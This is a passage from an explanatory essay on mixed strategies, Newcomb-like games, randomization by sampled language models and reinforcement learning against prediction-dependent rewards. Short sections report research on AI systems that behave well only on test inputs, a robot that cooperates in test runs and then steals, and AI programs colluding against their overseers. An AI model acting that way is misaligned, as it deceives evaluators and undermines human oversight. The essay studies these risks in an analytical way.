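Cooperation works only if the robot cannot tell whether Alice trusts it partially or fully. If it could, Bob could build a robot that always defects against partial trust and cooperates 83.3 percent of the time against full trust. Alice could then make no profit from either kind of trust, and cooperation would fail again.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the robot observes Alice's move before acting and always picks a response that leaves no way to make one player better off without making the other worse off. Letting Alice see its mix then never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. Bob can design the robot to treat her as harshly as possible after every move but one, and after that one to give her only as much as she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She then gains nothing by paying to see the robot's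 mix. The original trust game fits this description because the robot decides only after Alice has trusted it.

### Trust and coordination

Seeing the mix can also be valuable because Alice can learn from it which robot Bob has sent. In another of the paper's games, Alice and Bob separately choose to go to one of two meeting places or stay at home. Anyone who stays at home gets 1 point, and anyone who goes out and fails to meet the other gets nothing. If they meet, they play a trust game. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, both get 20, but if it defects, she loses 99 and Bob gets 40. If she walks out instead, Bob loses 99, while she gets 10 at the first place and 9 at the second.

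Without simulation, Alice and Bob both stay at home. Simulation lets Bob send robots that cooperate just often enough to be worth trusting, which is 91.6 percent of the time at the first place and 90.8 percent at the second. Alice prefers the first place and Bob slightly prefers the second. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot to the first place but sometimes to the second, so Alice has reason to find out where it is going.

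At a fee of 2 points, Bob chooses his own favourite 22 percent of the time and Alice examines the robot about 99 percent of the time. Alice averages 7.8 points and Bob averages 21.7. The paper's proof has Alice examining the robot about half the time, apparently because of an error in a ratio, but correcting it doesn't affect the result. The general theorem requires that the players prefer different places and that a walkout would hurt Bob enough to deter him from sending a robot that always defects.

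This equilibrium is more fragile than the one with partial trust. If Bob varied the meeting place too much, Alice would always examine the robot, and he would then always choose his own favourite. She would have no reason to keep paying, and both would end up at home.

There is probably no simple test for when seeing an agent's probabilities helps, because Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether it creates an equilibrium better for both players is NP-hard in general.

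### When Alice can see too much

Alice and Bob can both be worse off if Alice can predict Bob's actual action rather than only its probabilities. Suppose that after they cooperate, Bob has to put his profits in an account protected by a randomly generated password. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice could predict the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her in the first place. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that the password is random.

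In the formal version, Alice gains a little more than the balance if she guesses correctly and loses twice that amount if she is wrong. With three equally likely passwords, guessing therefore loses money on average. Kovařík and colleagues combine this game with the partial-trust game to prove that seeing the mix sometimes helps both players when seeing the action doesn't. Bob can safely cooperate here because Alice can't foresee the result of his randomizing, although that same unpredictability ruined the original trust game.

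### A predictor with something to lose

Bob resembles the chooser in *Cheating Omega*, who one-boxes just often enough for the predictor to fill the box. Both lower the probability of the rewarded act until it is close to the other side's threshold. But Alice's threshold depends on what she could lose. If a defecting robot could steal $200,000 from her, she would require it to cooperate at least 90.9 percent of the time. Omega loses nothing when someone takes both boxes, so its threshold depends only on how it wants to forecast. Omega also keeps predicting when people exploit its rule, so the chooser keeps her gain of up to $500. Alice can stop examining robots, in which case Bob loses the whole deal.

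Alice could adopt her own version of Nozick's rule by announcing that she will walk out on any robot that might defect. If Bob believed her, seeing the mix would support the same equilibrium as seeing the action. But following through would cost her money. Once she has found a 90 percent robot, trusting it is worth $8,000 and walking out is worth nothing. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she does whatever is best for her at that point, which rules out such threats. That assumption is reasonable for a single meeting, but a lender who deals with many Bobs might refuse the 90 percent robot to protect her reputation.

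Bob chooses the robot before Alice examines it, so his choice can causally affect whether she trusts it. EDT and CDT therefore don't disagree about his choice in the way they do about Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, if he is sure she will look, he should stop at 83.3 percent, because a worse robot would make her leave.

### A few test runs

Even if Alice can't see the robot's action or its mix, she might be able to run the robot several times with fresh random numbers. Kovařík and colleagues leave this case for future work. We can calculate what happens if $2,000 buys five independent runs and Alice walks out when the robot defects in any of them.

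Suppose, as before, that she examines the robot 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly. A robot that cooperates with probability r then earns Bob an average of

(100,000 − 80,000r) × (0.2 + 0.8r⁵).

Bob earns $20,000 if the robot always cooperates or always defects, and less if it randomizes, so he has no reason to send one that does. He can instead choose at random which robot to send, with a 98 percent chance of one that always cooperates and a 2 percent chance of one that always defects, as in the equilibrium where Alice sees the action. With only four runs, he would have a reason to send a randomizing robot, because one that cooperates with 98 percent probability would earn him about $20,260.

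Alice's threat to walk out is now credible because, in this equilibrium, a robot that defects in a test always defects, so she is right to refuse it. If Bob surprised her with a robot that cooperated in four runs out of five, she could still reasonably refuse, since 80 percent is below her threshold. But if it cooperated in 99 runs out of 100, she would probably conclude it was worth trusting, and Bob could start making it cooperate less often again. Alice can therefore do better with five samples than with exact knowledge of the mix.

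This assumes that the robot can't tell a test from a real encounter. A robot that could tell the difference would cooperate in all five runs and then steal the money. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests of AI systems have to account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

### Programs that examine each other

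In Alice and Bob's game, only one player can examine the other. In *open-source games*, the players submit programs that can read each other's code before they act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write such programs. If a program's code calls a random number generator whose output can't be predicted, reading the code would reveal the probability of each action but not which action the program will take, so both players could face Bob's temptation.

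Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, transparency does not affect the outcomes in which neither player randomizes over programs, which are the same as in the original game. Their example of such a hidden change is a program that behaves well on test inputs and differently on any others.

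In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible. They don't see this as good news, because cooperation in their experiments represents AI systems colluding against the people who oversee them. Their programs also don't randomize when they act, so the experiments don't directly test what happens when one side sees only the other's probabilities. They leave open whether more information always preserves the cooperation that less information allows. The password game shows that it doesn't when one player relies on the other being unable to predict a random draw.

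## Is a sampled language model a randomizing agent?

A language model nearly always runs with a random number generator, whereas Bob's robot has one only if Bob provides it. The software around the model uses random numbers to pick each piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. If you put Newcomb's problem to the same model many times, it may take one box in some runs and both in others. But the model usually hasn't decided to leave its choice to chance, so it is unclear whether it randomizes "consciously", as Nozick's rule requires. When researchers tell models to randomize, most models fail unless they have a source of random numbers or a method for making their own.

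### From scores to an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training fixes a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its *weights*. Given the text so far, the model uses its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

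exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j.

Suppose you ask for a one-word answer to Newcomb's problem, and only "one" and "both" have any real chance of coming next. If "one" scores 1 point higher than "both", the formula reduces to

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)).

At a temperature of 1, p is 73 percent. It rises to 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so p is 1. No temperature can bring p below one half, because "one" still has the higher score.

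The *decoder*, the software that picks the tokens, now draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "one" if the number is below 0.73 and "both" if it isn't. For a longer answer, the decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) writes a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and the seed. If you change only the seed, you get another sample from the same output distribution.

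*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that some settings also restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. One common setting keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit. If the limit were 70 percent and the model's p were 73 percent, the group would contain only "one", and the model would always take one box.

### Reasoning before the answer

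Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of one-boxing is then an average over all the reasoning texts that the model might write:

p = the sum, over texts, of P(text) × P(one-boxing given the text).

Suppose a model starts 60 percent of its runs by discussing the predictor's record, and takes one box in 95 percent of those runs. It starts the other 40 percent by noting that the boxes' contents are already fixed, and takes one box in only 10 percent of those. Its overall probability of taking one box, p, is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. But in any single run, the probability of one-boxing at the last word is roughly 95 or 10 percent, and neither is close to p.

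Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the final answer. They took one response from GPT-3.5 and, at each token position, swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent. They generated 30 continuations from each alternative and weighted the resulting answers by that alternative's probability.

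In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token of its response, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on it was almost certain to give the wrong answer. Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer changed from $504 to $3,528 when the model opened a parenthesis. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from none when the model kept track of a coin to 63 percent when it joined the last letters of several names.

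Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate, so some of the apparent changes could be due to chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller models with 200 continuations per branch, and with 1,000 for a couple of questions. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, but a few sharp changes remained. This suggests that most tokens have little effect on the answer and a few nearly determine it. The later experiments used only multiple-choice questions and fairly short reasoning, so the results may differ for longer reasoning.

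Written reasoning also lets temperature change which answer is most likely, because the most likely text can lead to a less likely answer. Suppose a model has three possible opening sentences, each treated as a single token for simplicity, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent at a temperature of 1. The most likely opening leads to two-boxing and the others lead to one-boxing, so p, the probability of one-boxing, is 60 percent. At a temperature of 0.25, the most likely opening has a probability of 61 percent and p falls to 39 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes both boxes.

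### Is the randomness just noise?

You could say that the model has already chosen and that the decoder sometimes outputs something else. The agent is then the network defined by the weights, and the decoder is part of its surroundings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) fits this view, since it describes the sampling step as "external to the model". Nozick's "consciously" wouldn't apply, because the agent wouldn't have based its choice on a random event.

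This account works well for a one-word answer when one option scores far above the other. It is less convincing when the gap is 1, because the only thing that marks "one" as the network's choice is its higher score. If the agent is only the network, we might equally say that it has chosen a p of 73 percent.

The higher score may also have little to do with the question. In one version of a game that Foster gave to Google's Gemma 4 31B, the model answered without reasoning. It chose a particular action in all 240 replies when the prompt listed that action first, and in none of the 240 replies when the prompt listed it second. Its answer to each prompt was completely predictable, even though it chose the action in half of all replies, as a fair coin would. A model's p is therefore defined only for a particular prompt, and a predictor who doesn't know the order of the options may have to estimate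 p as one half.

When the model reasons first, most of the random draws happen before it has made a choice that noise could disturb. Up to the 34th token, GPT-3.5 could still have named either actress. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say to some degree, whereas a language model may decide "on the fly". They add that a model with hidden reasoning might be different. But hidden reasoning also consists of sampled tokens, so the random draws would still happen where the user can't see them.

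The noise account is more plausible for the last few tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning may have committed it to an answer before it writes the answer down. The final draw then makes almost no difference, and the noise account leaves most of the variation between runs unexplained.

### Did training choose the mix?

We could instead treat the model and its decoder, across all possible runs, as the agent. Its act is then a probability distribution over choices, and each run is one sample from it. On this view, training set the distribution by adjusting the model's weights.

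Training changes a model's probabilities. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without letting them reason, and examined the probabilities for the first token. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66 percent. Its base version, trained only to predict text, gave no digit more than 14 percent. The two versions of OLMo 3 7B differed by about as much. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' randomness, cites earlier work that also found base versions better at producing random numbers.

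Training need not have selected these probabilities because they were useful. Nobody wants a random digit to be the same digit two times in three, so this bias is probably a side effect. Which mix training favours when the reward depends on a prediction is a separate question. Training also doesn't fix the mix completely, since whoever sets the temperature can move p from 73 to 62 percent without changing the weights.

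Another difficulty is that all mixes of equally good options have the same value. As Gibbard points out in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, if a mix is rational, so is each option in it. If a model were indifferent between taking one box and taking two, there would therefore be no more reason for a p of 73 percent than for 62 or 88 percent.

A better reason to select a mix is lack of memory. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of a driver who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each time she drives through without stopping, she has a 10 percent chance of a fine that costs her 20 units. Stopping wears out the car, and the total cost of K stops is 1.1 to the power K. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, but this requires her to remember what she did before. If she can't, her expected costs are:

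| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop 32 times, drive through 3 times (needs memory) | 27.1 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Never stop | 71.0 |
| Drive through with probability 0.1 each time | 27.4 |

The random policy is the best of the three that need no memory. This is true however long or well the driver thinks beforehand, so Icard regards it as a deeper reason to randomize than lack of time.

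A language model that starts each conversation afresh is in a similar position, because it can't see what it answered in its other runs. If the payoff depends on the pattern of answers over many runs, a developer could have good reason to make the model randomize its answers, as was true of the chooser whose three copies voted on the forecast. But in an ordinary Newcomb problem with a single choice and no copies, lack of memory gives no reason to randomize.

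Icard describes randomizing as making your action depend on a random device, and so giving up some authority over what you do. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, similarly describes random choice as delegating the final selection to a device such as a coin. A model that simply answers a question hasn't delegated anything in this sense. If anyone did, it was the developer who connected the decoder and set its temperature above zero.

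"Consciously" might therefore apply to the developer, but it doesn't naturally apply to the run that faces the boxes. If the developer's decision counted, Nozick's predictor would leave the box empty for nearly every sampled model, even one that takes both boxes once in a million runs.

### Can a model randomize on purpose?

Nozick's word "consciously" fits best when a model's written reasoning concludes that it should leave the choice to chance. The word can mean "deliberately" here, so we don't need to settle whether models have experiences. The agent in this case is a single run, consisting of the reasoning and the answer it leads to. Icard thinks leaving the choice to chance can be rational for an agent that has no time to think further, if the best option it has found so far involves randomizing.

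But an agent that decides to randomize must also be able to do it. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told language models to return "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. For every model tested, the share of "1" answers was nearly a step function of the requested probability, when it should have risen gradually.

Foster found the same pattern in newer models. He told six of them to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, testing nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent and varying the letters and their order. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 46 of 3,840. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Foster could vary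 the temperature on three of the models, and raising it didn't bring any of them to the requested probabilities.

A model might copy the strategy in *Cheating Omega* and resolve to one-box with probability 3/4. If it behaved like the models in Foster's experiment, it would take one box in practically every run. With a predictor that fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is above one half, it would usually get $1,000,000, not the average of $1,000,250 it was aiming for. Nozick's predictor might leave the box empty because the model had tried to randomize, and the model would then usually get nothing, even though it was as predictable as any one-boxer.

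### Knowing the right mix and playing it

In games, a model must also work out which mix to use. Foster tested this with a version of *matching pennies*. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row gains by matching (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column gains by mismatching. Foster varied Row's prize for matching on Top, up to four times the prize for matching on Bottom.

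In equilibrium, Row still plays Top half the time when its prize is larger. Like Alice's rate of examining robots, Row's mix depends only on the other player's payoffs, which haven't changed. With the larger prize, all six models chose Top too often. When they reasoned first, they chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies in the most uneven version. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people chose Top 96 percent of the time.

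Foster read a random selection of the models' replies and found that ignorance of the theory wasn't always the problem. In every selected reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and every one in which Haiku played Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

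Moving from a mix to one action is defensible in itself. In equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so Gibbard's point applies and either is as good as the mix. But other runs of the same model follow the same argument to the same action, and an opponent who has seen a few runs can exploit this.

Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the patrol inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the patrol chose all four with equal probability, the attack would succeed 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls to each model, the models' choices were so uneven that the attack would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

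### Supplying the coin

The most direct remedy is to give the model a random number. Foster let the six models call a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1 and decide whether and how to use it.

| Model | Average error in producing a stated probability, without the tool | With the tool | How often it used the tool in the uneven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | Nearly always |
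| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% in the most uneven game |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

The remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce in samples of this size. When the prompt stated the probability, the models used the tool almost every time. In the games, where nobody told them to randomize, several models often didn't use it. An opponent could still earn 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Nemotron often used the tool but chose the wrong mix when it played Column.

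A tool can also be less random than it appears. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code. The code called a standard random number function, but the results hardly varied from run to run, apparently because the environment restarted with the same seed each time. The results improved when the prompt told the models to use the current time as a seed, though not every model did so reliably.

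*Verbalized rejection sampling* uses outside randomness less directly. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had a computer propose 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip and asked the model whether to accept the proposal. If the model rejected it, the computer flipped again. To produce 1 with probability 0.3, the model should accept every 0 and accept each 1 with probability 3/7. Out of 70 proposals, it would accept all of the roughly 35 zeros and about 15 of the roughly 35 ones, so about 30 percent of the accepted proposals would be ones.

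Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 target probabilities, collecting 100 samples for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The computer's coin now supplies some of the randomness, although the model still has to accept some proposals at random, which is the kind of task it does badly. When they removed the coin and always proposed a 1, the error was about 12 points, so the wording of the prompt helped as well.

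Misaki and Akiba's method needs no outside source of randomness. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string. In many replies, the models added up the characters' numerical codes and used the remainder after division. This can produce a nearly fair coin flip from biased characters. For example, if each code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the sum of five codes is odd with probability 50.5 percent.

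Misaki and Akiba tried the method on five models. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 to answer heads with 30 percent probability, the method shrank the gap between its answers and the target by 98 percent, to about what a pseudorandom generator achieved. The method also let DeepSeek-R1 roughly break even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. But QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the method on a fair coin.

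Gu and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that models asked to invent their own seed kept choosing the same few seeds. The results probably differ because a seed is a single choice, whereas a long string combines many small ones. The string's unpredictability still comes from the decoder. At temperature zero, a model can write a string that looks random, but it will write the same string whenever it gets the same prompt.

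Showing the model its earlier answers works less well. Foster had models make ten choices in a row with a record of the previous ones. When the stated probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce only about 12 such sequences. The proportions are right, but anyone who has seen nine of the choices can predict the tenth. The same dependence between choices may explain an apparently contrary result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), which reports that models were surprisingly good at generating samples. Their samples sometimes matched the target even more closely than a true random sampler's did, and samples that regularly do so aren't independent draws.

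### Which of these is conscious randomizing?

A model that calls a random number tool and follows the result is doing what Nozick described, and so is one that writes a string to calculate its choice from. In the second case, the randomness comes from the same decoder that would have run anyway, and the only difference is how the model uses it in its reasoning.

Two models can therefore have the same p and get very different average payoffs under Nozick's rule. Suppose both take one box with probability 0.73, one because it calculated its choice from a random string and the other because its reasoning happens to reach different conclusions in different runs. Suppose also that the predictor applies Nozick's rule only to deliberate randomizing and otherwise predicts the more likely act. The first model would average $270 and the second $1,000,270. To tell them apart, the predictor has to forecast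 what the models' reasoning will contain as well as how often they take one box.

It may still be unclear whether a model is a randomizing agent, because it might decide to flip a coin in one run out of ten and argue for a definite choice in the other nine. If the agent is a single run, the predictor needs to know whether that run will flip a coin. If the agent is the model over all its runs, someone has to decide how much deliberate randomizing is enough for the predictor to leave the box empty. Nozick's rule doesn't settle this, because he was thinking of a person who would make the choice once.

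### How much do answers to Newcomb's problem vary?

We can't infer a model's p in Newcomb's problem from the experiments on coin flips and matching pennies, because a coin-flip prompt calls for a mix, while in Newcomb's problem there are arguments for each act. If the model's reasoning settles on the same argument every time, p will be close to 0 or 1. With reasoning, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to most of the prompts in the uneven games. But one early token could determine which of two well-known arguments the reasoning follows, and p would then be somewhere in between.

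Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024, which could supply the prompts for a test. The test would need repeated answers to each prompt, each in a fresh conversation. With only one answer per prompt, a model that took one box in 70 questions out of 100 might have a p of 0.7 on all of them, or a p of 1 on 70 and 0 on the rest. The test should also vary the order of the options and report the results for each order separately, since averaging over them can make a fixed preference for the first option look like a coin flip.

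The number of repetitions needed depends on the fill rule. If a model takes one box 20 times out of 20, we can be 95 percent confident only that its p is above about 0.86. That is enough for a predictor that fills the box when p is above one half. We would need about 6,000 one-boxing answers in a row to show with the same confidence that p is above 99.95 percent, the threshold from the comments on *Cheating Omega*.

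## Which mix does a learning agent settle on when its reward depends on a prediction?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Suppose we train a system this way on many rounds of Newcomb's problem, with a new prediction in each round. If the predictor foresees the system's actual choice, the system learns to take one box. If the predictor knows only p, the system's probability of one-boxing, ordinary training tends to push p down, even when every value of p has the same average payoff as in the first case.

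### Environments that respond to the policy

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. When there is only one situation, as in Newcomb's problem, a policy is a mix. Standard reinforcement learning assumes rewards depend only on the situation and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which rewards and the next situation can also depend directly on the policy.

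One of its examples is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the experiment seems to favour careful driving. But if the cars always drive carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers will cut in front of them and journeys will take much longer. The daily experiment can't show this, because it compares two actions under a single policy.

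In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box. This is the proportional fill rule with smaller prizes, and careful driving corresponds to two-boxing.

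Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees the action itself, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which one action yields more reward than the other. They consider it more realistic for an AI's reward to depend on its policy. A program can choose at least pseudorandomly, and someone with its source code can predict its action probabilities or estimate them by running it repeatedly.

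### Why learning can stop only at a ratifiable mix

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings. In a one-situation problem, the learner updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × reward,

where a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries the others.

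Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually takes only the actions that look best and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on p = 0.9 in their Newcomb's problem, its estimates would approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. Two-boxing would then look better, so the learner would almost stop one-boxing, and p would not stay at 0.9. The same argument rules out every p above zero. At p = 0, one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing 5, so the learner has no reason to change. The only mix it can settle on therefore earns 5, half of what it could get.

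The estimates become accurate only if the learner never stops trying both actions. A learner that stops exploring early might settle on one-boxing because it hasn't found out that two-boxing pays more.

### Learners that never settle

When rewards change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the best-looking action with a fixed high probability, such as 99 percent, and otherwise tries another. None of its possible policies gives the two cities equal probability, so it keeps switching which city it favors.

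A *softmax* learner can hold a mix because it turns its estimates into probabilities, using the same formula as language models. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant where a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. The best mix, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They simulated at least 20,000 runs at each of many cooling speeds, and the learner reliably reached this mix if its temperature fell slowly enough.

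Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable mix gives each action a probability of one-third, but a softmax learner near that mix tends to move away from it. They prove that its policy almost certainly never settles.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, in which the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same mix of moves. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would always draw, but paper would then look better, and after paper, scissors. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, staying on each for longer and longer. The only ratifiable mix is to play each move equally often. This averages −3, the worst result of any mix, so a learner that never settles can do better than one that settles on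 it.

This may also be true in Newcomb's problem. Consider an epsilon-greedy learner that explores 1 percent of the time and averages all its past rewards for each act. This calculation is new and uses Bell and colleagues' payoffs. If the learner starts out mostly one-boxing, it averages 9.9 when it takes one box and 14.9 when it occasionally takes both, so it soon switches to two-boxing. The opaque box is then usually empty, and two-boxing earns only 5.1 on average. This lowers the learner's recorded average for two-boxing until it switches back. In the long run, these periods of mostly two-boxing take up about 1 percent of the rounds. The learner takes one box about 98 percent of the time and earns nearly 9.9 per round.

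This learner does well because its records are out of date. Its average reward for two-boxing combines periods when the box was usually full with periods when it was usually empty, so that average partly reflects the effect of changing policy. If the learner starts out mostly two-boxing, its rare attempts at one-boxing get almost no reward, and it keeps mostly two-boxing. The theorem thus shows where a value-based learner can settle, but not what it will usually do.

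Results on Newcomb's problem are therefore hard to interpret without details of the predictor and the learner. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that unmodified algorithms reach the choice with the highest expected utility. This result would be unsurprising if their predictor predicted the act itself.

### The same average payoff, but opposite lessons

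*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities directly, without estimating the value of each action. Developers often use them to train language models. Bell and colleagues leave these methods for future work, but we can use the standard update rule to work out what the simplest one does in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes. This derivation is new.

Let the learner control a number x, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that raising x makes one-boxing more likely. After each round, the learner changes x by a small learning rate times the reward, multiplied by 1 − p if it took one box and by −p if it took both. If A is the average reward in one-boxing rounds and B the average in two-boxing rounds, the average change in x is proportional to

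p × (1 − p) × A − (1 − p) × p × B = p(1 − p)(A − B).

Learning therefore raises p when A is greater than B, and lowers it when B is greater.

Suppose the learner one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the box by an independent draw with the same probability. The box is then full with probability p whichever act the learner samples. One-boxing earns $1,000,000p on average and two-boxing earns $1,000 more at every p, so learning pushes p towards 0.

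If the predictor knows which action the agent's randomization will produce, one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000. Because one-boxing earns $999,000 more, learning pushes the agent's probability of one-boxing towards 1.

But the average payoff at any p is the same with both predictors, so raising p by one percentage point adds $9,990 with either one. With the independent draw, the learner gains $10,000 because the box is full more often and loses $10 because it takes both boxes less often. The update rule compares the two acts at a fixed p, so it reflects only the $10 loss.

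The downward push is also weak. At p = 1/2, the contents of the box vary so much that a learner would need about two million rounds of each act to detect the $1,000 difference with 95 percent confidence. Over a short run, chance could easily move p the wrong way. Against a predictor that knows the sample, the learner needs only one round of each act to detect the difference.

The table extends the calculation to other fill rules.

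| Fill rule | Average reward for one-boxing minus two-boxing, at a fixed p | Where the policy gradient pushes p | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full if the actual sample is one-boxing | +$999,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Full if an independent draw is one-boxing | −$1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Full if p is above one half | −$1,000 | 0 | As little above one half as possible |
| Nozick's rule | −$1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Under the rule that fills the box when p is above one half, a learner that starts at p = 0.9 earns slightly more as p falls, so training would look successful at first. When p reaches one half, average earnings drop to about $500. Two-boxing still earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so p keeps falling.

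All this assumes that the learner's act in one round doesn't affect later predictions. If the predictor expected the learner to repeat its last act, one-boxing would cost $1,000 now and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box in the next round. A learner that cared about future rewards would then take one box for ordinary causal reasons.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) describes a similar gap. A policy is *stable* if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and *optimal* if it gets the most reward once the environment has responded. In a simplified version of the paper's example, action X gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2m and action Y gives 0.5 + 0.2m, where m is the probability of X. Y is better whenever m is above zero, so the stable policy always chooses Y and averages 0.5. The optimal policy chooses X a quarter of the time and averages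 0.525.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a policy on the environment it has just produced leads to a stable policy, and so does taking repeated gradient steps. Their proofs add a penalty that discourages extreme policies and assume that the environment doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the policy. The proofs don't cover Newcomb's problem with its million-dollar prize, but the failure there has the same cause, which is that each update treats the environment as fixed even though the update will change it.

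### A language model trained against its own samples

The 2026 LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tests this kind of training on the language model Kimi K2.6. The prompts put the model in a prisoner's dilemma with another instance of itself. An instance that cooperates loses one point and gives the other instance two.

At each training step, the experimenters sampled 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. They scored each response by its average result against the other 15, which were independent draws from the same mix. They then reinforced each response according to how far its score was above or below the group average. According to the post, this game corresponds to Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose probability of filling the box equals the agent's probability of one-boxing.

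If the model cooperates 90 percent of the time, a response that cooperates scores 0.8 on average and one that defects scores 1.8. Defecting is one point better at every rate of cooperation, so training favours it. Before training, the model had sometimes cooperated because it reasoned that two identical instances must give the same answer. But two samples from the same model can differ, and training rewarded the ones that defected.

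If each response had faced an exact duplicate of itself, cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0, so the scoring would have reinforced cooperation instead of defection. With either kind of opponent, a model that cooperates with probability p averages exactly p points, so the contrast is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

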